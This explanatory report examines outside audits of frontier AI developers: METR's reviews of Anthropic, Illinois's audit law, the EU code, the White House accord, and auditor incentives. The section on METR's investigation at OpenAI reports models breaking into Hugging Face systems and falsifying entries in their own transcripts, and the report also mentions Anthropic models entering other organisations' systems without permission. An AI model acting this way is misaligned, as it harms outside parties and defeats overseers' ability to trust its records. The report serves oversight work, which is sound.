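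Training records cover the data, computing power and rewards that produced a model, and can help an auditor rule out rival explanations. In an 11-week assessment that ended in October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had figures for the computing power used in training and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Querying the models could not have ruled out that explanation, but even with the extra access, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks.

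By reading a company's documents, a reviewer can find weaknesses in how it reasons from evidence to conclusions, without access to a model. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey about the use of AI. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

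But a company chooses what to write in a document, and it may give different readers different versions. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Using the private report and other internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

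Interviews help an auditor work out what the documents mean. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Who arranges the interviews also matters. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis that found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed several major violations. The analysis partly blamed managers who had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

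Control over timing can distort an audit too. In a study of 205 hospitals in England, patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, although announced visits could be better for identifying organisational problems. An AI auditor could agree a date for interviews but sample the system's records from weeks the company did not know about in advance.

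### Testing a model without exposing it

An auditor can sometimes test a product thoroughly while the vendor keeps its workings secret. In NIST's facial recognition tests, developers submit compiled software, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. NIST decides what to test, runs the software on its own machines with photographs the developers haven't seen, and calculates the error rates itself.

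This mediated access also limits the scope. NIST can measure how often the submitted version confuses two people, but without the training data it can't confirm why. It doesn't learn whether a police force uses the same version or what its officers do with a match. Vendors take part voluntarily, so the results don't cover companies that choose not to.

The method is harder to apply to frontier models because they need far more hardware and developers have strong reasons to keep the weights on their own computers. Auditors therefore usually send their questions to the developer's servers. This keeps the weights private, but the developer could record the questions and train a later model on them. One solution would be to put the model and the questions on a secure machine that neither side fully controls and release only the scores.

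Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to mediate auditors' access to company records. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could analyse or summarise material that the company won't show to any outsider, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

### How AI developers arranged outside assessments

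Contracts for assessments that use non-public information are usually written case by case, and the public rarely sees them. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. METR now publishes some of its terms. The table compares four of METR's assessments of Anthropic in 2026. The sources are METR (2026) for the first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for the third, and Lorica and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for the last.

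| Subject and date of publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, all from Anthropic; a few tests by METR over ten business days | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Included five tasks that METR ran over ten business days | Same |
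| Misalignment section of a risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Speed of AI research, November | Internal data on models, computing power and staffing; about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could say that it had |

Wider access came with heavier redaction. In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The October review, which relied on one document, had no redactions. A reviewer who has seen few secrets will write little that needs redacting, so an unredacted report is not evidence of wide access.

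Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for an assessment whose conclusions depend on facts that the report does not state. He doesn't mean it as a criticism, because outsiders may have no other way to learn anything from confidential evidence. But readers have to rely on the assessor's judgement. METR says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. An assessor with both versions can at least tell readers whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

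Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

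Edwards and Chiodo also fear that auditors who work beside a company's staff will come to identify with them. This drawback of deep access could narrow an audit without any change to the written scope, because auditors may hesitate to pursue questions that would embarrass people they work with. Rotating auditors would reduce the danger, but each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

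### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated how the models had behaved, and OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the investigation's scope and terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of an assessment's terms.

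On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to the incident. The first six resemble questions METR had already published for investigating such incidents, and OpenAI requested the seventh.

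The agreement left out three other topics from METR's published list: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The Decoder had reported that METR wanted independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour, and several of the excluded topics concern causes. One researcher mentioned that the models had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might have explained why they acted on each other's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

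OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said publicly that similar behaviour had occurred during training since May, and that the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July.

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It supplied about 80 transcripts, which record a model's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. The full record of the models' messages to each other arrived late on the last day. The investigators reported that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was, and OpenAI invited them back.

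After a second two-day visit, the investigators' analysis suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30 percent. For a third two-day visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. The combined set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90 percent of the models' activity on the message board.

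The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only during the third visit that some models had falsified entries in their own transcripts, in about 7 percent of the set. A random selection of 285 transcripts, the size of the earlier set, would have contained about 20 of these, so the size of that set does not explain why they were missed. Either OpenAI's selection had left most of them out, or the investigators had too little time to notice them.

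Some limits remained to the end. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either, so they could study what it had done but not rerun it with different instructions to test an explanation. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they relied on AI agents that produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found errors they had missed for some time and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

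The investigators accepted no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest assurance level. Without free credits, an auditor would need a large budget for computing alone, but accepting them makes the auditor depend on the auditee for tools as well as data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions marked in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. Fortune (2026) reported public criticism of the short time on site and of OpenAI's limits on the scope, while Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI gave outsiders more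 evidence than companies usually do but kept several of the most important questions off-limits. Readers can at least learn about these limits from the report, whereas HireVue's announcement gave the public no such account.

### Should the developer or the auditor control the scope?

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments should go. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and developers should protect training data and model weights. The Forum's report describes its members' practices and does not cover regulatory compliance or auditing more broadly, so it is not a design for audits required by law.

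There are good reasons for this position. Few organisations can do the work well. A developer knows which of its results are close to a danger threshold and would be worth repeating, and it knows when a test is still being designed, which is when a reviewer's advice is most useful. Each additional person who sees a model's weights or the details of a biological weapons test also adds to the risk of a leak. The Forum acknowledges that narrow assessments miss things, because documents describe how a safeguard should work and may not reflect how it works in practice.

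Some of METR's work supports the Forum's position. METR's review of Anthropic's February report had a narrow scope but still reached an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but did not do so.

The OpenAI investigation is evidence against letting the developer choose the material. OpenAI was still working out what had happened, so it could not know which transcripts would be most informative, and its first selections covered less than a third of the activity. Even an unintentional error like this could mislead an auditor who accepted the selection. The Forum also expects reviewers to notice when a developer uses supportive data and dismisses contrary findings, but a reviewer who sees only what the developer considers necessary may be unable to do so.

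Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to be free to widen the scope. Their strongest argument is that nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need. At OpenAI, the investigators discovered that the data was incomplete only by analysing it, and they learned of the falsified entries only after they received more data. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a much less reliable account.

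Security is a weaker objection to this than it seems. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, with investigators who worked on its premises. METR's rules for protecting secrets include six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Such measures reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, and a less careful auditor should not get the same access.

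Time is a more serious constraint. Even with six days and $400,000 of computing, Wijk and colleagues left several findings only partly checked. If they had also examined training and safeguards in the same six days, they would have learned less about each. A right to widen the scope helps little without a right to more time, but an open-ended audit could become expensive for a company that has done nothing wrong.

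A workable compromise would start with a written scope that the company can comment on. The auditor could then extend the scope to anything that might change the answer to an agreed question, such as missing transcripts or the training that might explain a model's behaviour. Examining an unrelated part of the company would require a new agreement or a regulator's order. The company could refuse a request if it gave a reason, such as security, but the auditor would publish the refusal.

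The auditor would also have to decide how a refusal affects the conclusion. Shlegeris describes the dilemma. Giving a company a bad mark for withholding information encourages it to disclose, but the mark may be wrong. If the assessor makes a best guess instead, a company that is doing unusually badly gains by staying silent. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result. An auditor could avoid guessing by recording "access refused" as the result for that question. A regulator or customer could then treat the refusal as a failure if the question was important enough.

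## Audit requirements for frontier AI developers

The outside investigation at OpenAI took place only because both sides agreed to it. In 2026, American politicians began to seek outside audits of frontier developers. An Illinois law will require a yearly audit from 2028, while a California law lets developers volunteer for one. Six companies have also promised President Donald Trump that they will hire auditors. In the European Union, a code of practice published in 2025 commits its signatories to outside evaluations of their most capable models.

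The table compares the three arrangements that commit developers to some kind of outside examination.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, with civil penalties | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act | None |
| Who is examined? | Developers above thresholds for computing power and revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The six companies that signed |
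| Against what? | The Act's section on safety frameworks, including the developer's own framework | Each systemic risk the developer has identified; no common pass mark | Whether the company's controls work |
| By whom? | An auditor the developer hires | Evaluators the developer appoints | An auditor or evaluator the company hires |
| How often? | Yearly | As part of assessing a model, with exceptions | Not stated |
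| What follows? | A published summary and redacted report; possible penalties | A report on the model to the AI Office | A report to a committee of the company's board |

### Whom Illinois will audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and the first to also require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

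The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

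From January 2027, each of these companies must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then check the list for missing audits, which nobody can do for hiring tools in New York City. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The duty to have a safety framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have almost no conduct under the Illinois law to examine. Large developers already publish frameworks because California requires them to, but an auditor doing a first audit late in 2028 would have far more to test. The Act allows either timing, since it requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor but does not set the period the audit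 covers or a deadline for finishing it.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit tests compliance with Section 10 of the Act, under which a large frontier developer must:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks;
- publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, by default every three months;
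- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

As worded, the statute requires a narrower audit than the law firm Cooley describes, which would cover compliance with the whole Act. The audit requirement doesn't extend to the sections that set deadlines for reporting incidents and protect whistleblowers. A developer could therefore miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and still get a clean audit, unless its framework repeated the deadline.

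The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the subject further. The harm must pass the thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The audit therefore does not cover discrimination by a chatbot or users' emotional dependence on one.

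The ban on misleading statements could be the hardest part to audit. For example, the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report gave different accounts of how much AI had sped up the company's research. An Illinois auditor would have the right to read both versions, and would then have to decide whether such a difference was materially misleading or whether the public statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the Act permits.

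At the end of the audit, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The Act defines neither term, so auditors could apply different standards and still satisfy it. If a developer broke its own rules in four of 40 release decisions, one auditor could call 90 percent substantial compliance, while another could treat a single release without a required safety test as a failure.

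The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do it. This is probably the most demanding part of the audit, because an organisation chart doesn't show whether a safety officer can stop a release.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the developer published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to work on its premises. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. His work gives him an interest in strong rights for auditors, but METR's use of interviews at Anthropic supports his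 view. An Illinois auditor would do well to get both interviews and tests written into the contract.

The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors of frontier AI, unlike financial auditors, do not yet have such standards, so for the first few years each audit firm will largely have to choose its own methods and explain them in the report.

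### A yardstick that developers write themselves

The audit's most unusual feature is that the developer writes part of the criterion. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including setting danger thresholds, deciding on safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights and managing risks from internal use. The Act does not specify any threshold or how strong safeguards should be, so a framework that describes a lax approach to all ten would appear to meet the requirement.

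The developer must then comply with what it wrote, which gives it a reason to write vaguely. Suppose developer A promises that an outside team will spend at least four weeks before each release testing whether the new model can help with biological weapons. It releases five models in a year, and one gets only two weeks of testing. Developer B promises "appropriate outside testing" and gives each of its five models one week.

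Developer A has paid for 18 weeks of testing and developer B for five. But A broke its own framework and B did not, so only A's auditor has to consider whether to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty against A. To avoid another breach, A's lawyers might change "at least four weeks" to "normally four weeks" the next year.

The Act puts some limits on this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics can see when it has weakened a promise. But the developer seems able to make the change before publishing it. It could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new rule on 31 March. The auditor therefore needs a dated copy of every version and should compare each release with the rule in force on the day of the release.

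A self-written framework also has advantages. Developers understand their own models better than legislators do, and they can revise a framework in weeks if a new danger appears. A statute with fixed tests could be out of date before the first audit. The framework also makes voluntary promises legally binding. If a developer writes that it follows a particular security standard, it must do so, and an outside auditor will check.

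An auditor could give developers less reason to write vague commitments by reporting how much of the framework was specific enough to test. For example, the auditor might report that 25 of the framework's 60 commitments were testable and that the developer kept 24 of those. A reader who saw only the success rate of 96 percent would miss the 35 commitments that nobody could check. The Act sets only minimum contents for the report, so an auditor can add such a count, but the developer is the client and may not want it.

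### What happens after an Illinois audit

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It may redact the report on the same grounds even when the state asks to see it, so the attorney general might have to decide whether to sue without seeing the auditor's best evidence.

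The Act does not require the developer to correct a deviation. A developer violates the Act if it fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and nobody else can sue under the Act.

These sums are small for the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at their second assurance level, in which the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, at $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first audit could pay no more in penalties than a thorough audit would have cost, though the penalty for skipping another would probably exceed that cost. The embarrassment of being the only company on the state's list without an audit may matter more than either penalty.

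The same figures weaken the argument that audits would be a heavy burden. The duty applies only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and a $1 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.2 percent of its revenue.

### Arguments over the Illinois law

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, argues for "responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The audit adds an outside check that California's and New York's laws lack. Under those laws, a developer publishes a framework and reports on its own performance, and the public must rely on the developer's account unless the state investigates.

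The audit duty is also the part of the bill that some industry groups dislike, according to FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. One reason, Cooley explains, is that an audit report could show regulators where a company's practice differs from its policy and give plaintiffs evidence. Cooley gains from this concern because it advises developers and offers to guide them through the audits. The risk to developers is still real, but the public benefits if a report helps the attorney general find violations.

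Worry about lawsuits could still make audits worse. Cooley suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. If a company routed frank discussions of risk through its lawyers, the auditor might see only the polished conclusions. The right to "reasonably necessary" materials doesn't settle what happens when a necessary document is privileged.

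Another objection is that Illinois has required audits before anyone knows how to do them well. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Ajeya Cotra of METR made a similar point about tests for loss of control. METR performs such assessments, so it has both expertise and a stake in how the law defines them. The objection is strongest for questions about what a model might do. An auditor doesn't need new evaluation methods to check whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether its safety committee met before a release.

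Illinois is the only state that requires audits, and most of its other terms resemble those of California and New York. State audit rules are therefore not yet much of a patchwork, although companies also complain that each state is making its own rules, and Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork emerging.

### California and Virginia

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires frameworks and incident reports but not audits.

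On 9 September 2026, California adopted two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 provides for the state to designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), that can assess AI systems. Developers decide whether to use them. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 called these bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and gave developers a strong incentive to take part. A developer could have used a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

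Such a defence would give developers a good reason to volunteer, but also a strong reason to choose a lenient verifier. An injured person could lose a case because a private body had approved the model, even if that body had examined it badly. Without the defence, an injured person keeps the right to sue, but developers gain less by volunteering. The developers most confident of passing are then the most likely to volunteer, and a regulator would learn least about the others. Customers or insurers could change this by requiring an assessment before they sign a contract.

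The public registry at least shows who claims to do this work, which is useful because Illinois leaves developers to judge whether an auditor has "demonstrated competence". As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would also have let people report misconduct by registered auditors. But the registry does not accredit auditors, so being listed does not prove that an auditor is competent.

Virginia has been more cautious still. Its HB 797 provides for a study and places no audit duty on developers.

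### Outside evaluations under Europe's code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers can meet these duties by following the code of practice. Those that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance in some other way.

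Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories test their own models and also appoint qualified, independent outside evaluators for each systemic risk they have identified. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

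The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but the developer is the one who compares the two models. If the developer misjudges the new model's abilities, no outsider is involved who might notice the mistake.

The exception for failed searches reflects the shortage of specialist evaluators, but it could also reward a half-hearted search. A developer that offers evaluators a low fee, one week and no access to internal information may well get no suitable reply. The AI Office could discourage this by asking what terms the developer offered, as well as whether it made a call for evaluators.

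Evaluators under the European code study what a model can do, while Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its procedures. An Illinois auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly even if the developer's tests had missed a dangerous ability. A European evaluator might find the ability but never learn that managers had ignored an earlier warning about it.

Illinois requires a large developer to describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer must also disclose in its transparency reports the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it could apparently report that none were.

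### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. It describes four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

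The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, presents it as continuing the government's self-regulatory approach. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures could later become law.

The accord is broader than the Illinois Act in one respect. It says companies should ensure their models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways, and sets no minimum level of harm. The signatories had good reason to include this. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Under the Illinois Act, these incidents would count as catastrophes only if the harm was enormous.

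The accord is much less clear about what the auditor should examine. In Mascellino's account, the auditor assesses whether the controls are working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The two descriptions could lead to different audits. A model might behave well all year while the alarm meant to detect bad behaviour was switched off, and an auditor who examined only the model would miss the problem.

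In December, the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. (The December list names SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk leads both.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the schedule:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
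| By 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| By 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is complying |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to apply have been written. The companies will write those standards, as they write their frameworks in Illinois. The board committee will meet too early to consider a finished audit, since even the lightest kind that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

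The list of commitments names no auditors and leaves most decisions about scope open. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a two-week review of one control on one model, with a confidential report to its board. It could also hire a large team with access to everything. Anthropic has already given people from METR employee-like access, and that arrangement might count because the accord accepts an "evaluator".

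If the six companies keep to the schedule in their voluntary pledge, all of them will have an auditor a year before Illinois requires one, and the first contracts could show what works. But companies varied widely in how well they publicly showed that they had kept their 2023 safety commitments to the White House. The new pledge would be easier to check if each company published the auditor's name, the questions in the contract and the date it expected the report.

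### Federal bills and their effect on Illinois

Congress could replace these arrangements with a national rule. Proposals include Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from Representative Obernolte's office. Their effect on audits will depend partly on whether Congress overrides state law.

If it doesn't, the Illinois General Assembly has provided another route. The state's emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the Illinois Act, but only if those rules meet several conditions. Among other things, they must require independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter.

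A federal law that only required companies to publish safety plans would fail this test, and the Illinois audits would continue. A law that sent government inspectors into the companies might provide stronger scrutiny than a hired auditor, but the state would have to decide whether an inspector counts as an independent third party. The White House accord is very unlikely to qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

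### A standards body run by the industry

Auditors still lack settled methods in Illinois and settled criteria under the accord. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an organisation for AI safety standards that could supply both. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

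The model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects the brokers and fines those who break them. Clayton knows this system well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA.

Comparing an AI standards body to FINRA makes the body look stronger than it is if it has no government oversight. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can expel them, and expulsion usually ends their business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. If an AI standards body had neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor, a company that disliked a standard could leave, and nobody outside the industry could reject a standard that was too weak.

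There are good arguments for letting the industry write the first draft of the standards. The companies have most of the relevant experience and could agree on common tests faster than a legislature could. Common tests would also make audits comparable, which separate frameworks do not. The danger is that the companies would choose standards they already meet.

In Illinois, such standards could gain legal weight without a further vote. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and its auditor must follow generally accepted standards and best practices. If the new body's documents became the accepted standard for both, the companies would have jointly written the rules for their own conduct and for their auditors. The state could limit this by publishing guidance on which standards it considers adequate, or by asking auditors to report where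 an industry standard is weaker than a national or international one.

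## Who pays, picks and supervises the auditors

Both the Illinois law and the White House accord let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. The same arrangement is common in accounting, pollution control and vehicle testing, where researchers have measured how it affects the results.

### How a company can reward leniency

A company that needs a clean report for a regulator may care little whether the report is accurate. If its auditor finds a serious fault, the company can hire a different auditor the next year. Other companies learn which auditors are strict, and the lenient ones win more business. An auditor that expects this has a financial incentive to overlook faults, or to do so little work that it never finds them, even if nobody offers a bribe. The incentive is stronger if the auditor also hopes to sell the company consulting services.

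An auditor that thinks only about money will be lenient if

*q* × *V* + *s* > *d* × *L*

where *q* is how much a lenient report raises the chance of keeping the client, *V* is the future profit from that client, *s* is what the auditor saves by doing less work, *d* is the chance that someone catches a false report, and *L* is what the auditor then loses.

Suppose a lenient report raises an auditor's chance of keeping a client from 50 to 90 percent, the client is worth $2 million in future profit, and skipping some tests saves $100,000. Leniency is then worth 0.4 × $2,000,000 + $100,000 = $900,000. If a supervisor catches one false report in 20, and an auditor who is caught loses $10 million of business, the expected cost of leniency is only $500,000. Catching one in ten would raise that cost to $1 million and make honesty more profitable. A regulator could also assign auditors to companies.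 A lenient report would then no longer improve the auditor's chance of keeping the client, so leniency would be worth only the $100,000 saved on tests.

Unpaid evaluators can face the same pressure. The outside investigators at OpenAI took no fee, but an organisation that depends on access to unreleased models can lose that access if a developer stops inviting it.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

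The Indian state of Gujarat has required third-party audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The original rules included safeguards such as recertifying audit teams every two years and barring firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors could not have taken all the measurements.

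In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules. This experiment is separate from their study of inspectors' discretion.

| Feature | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
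| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated 20 percent of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The second team came from engineering colleges that never competed for these audits. Its staff measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that were still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

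Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of chimney readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors had apparently invented figures that complied with the limit but were not suspiciously low.

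Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year). The same firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

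About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules also affected the average, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations.

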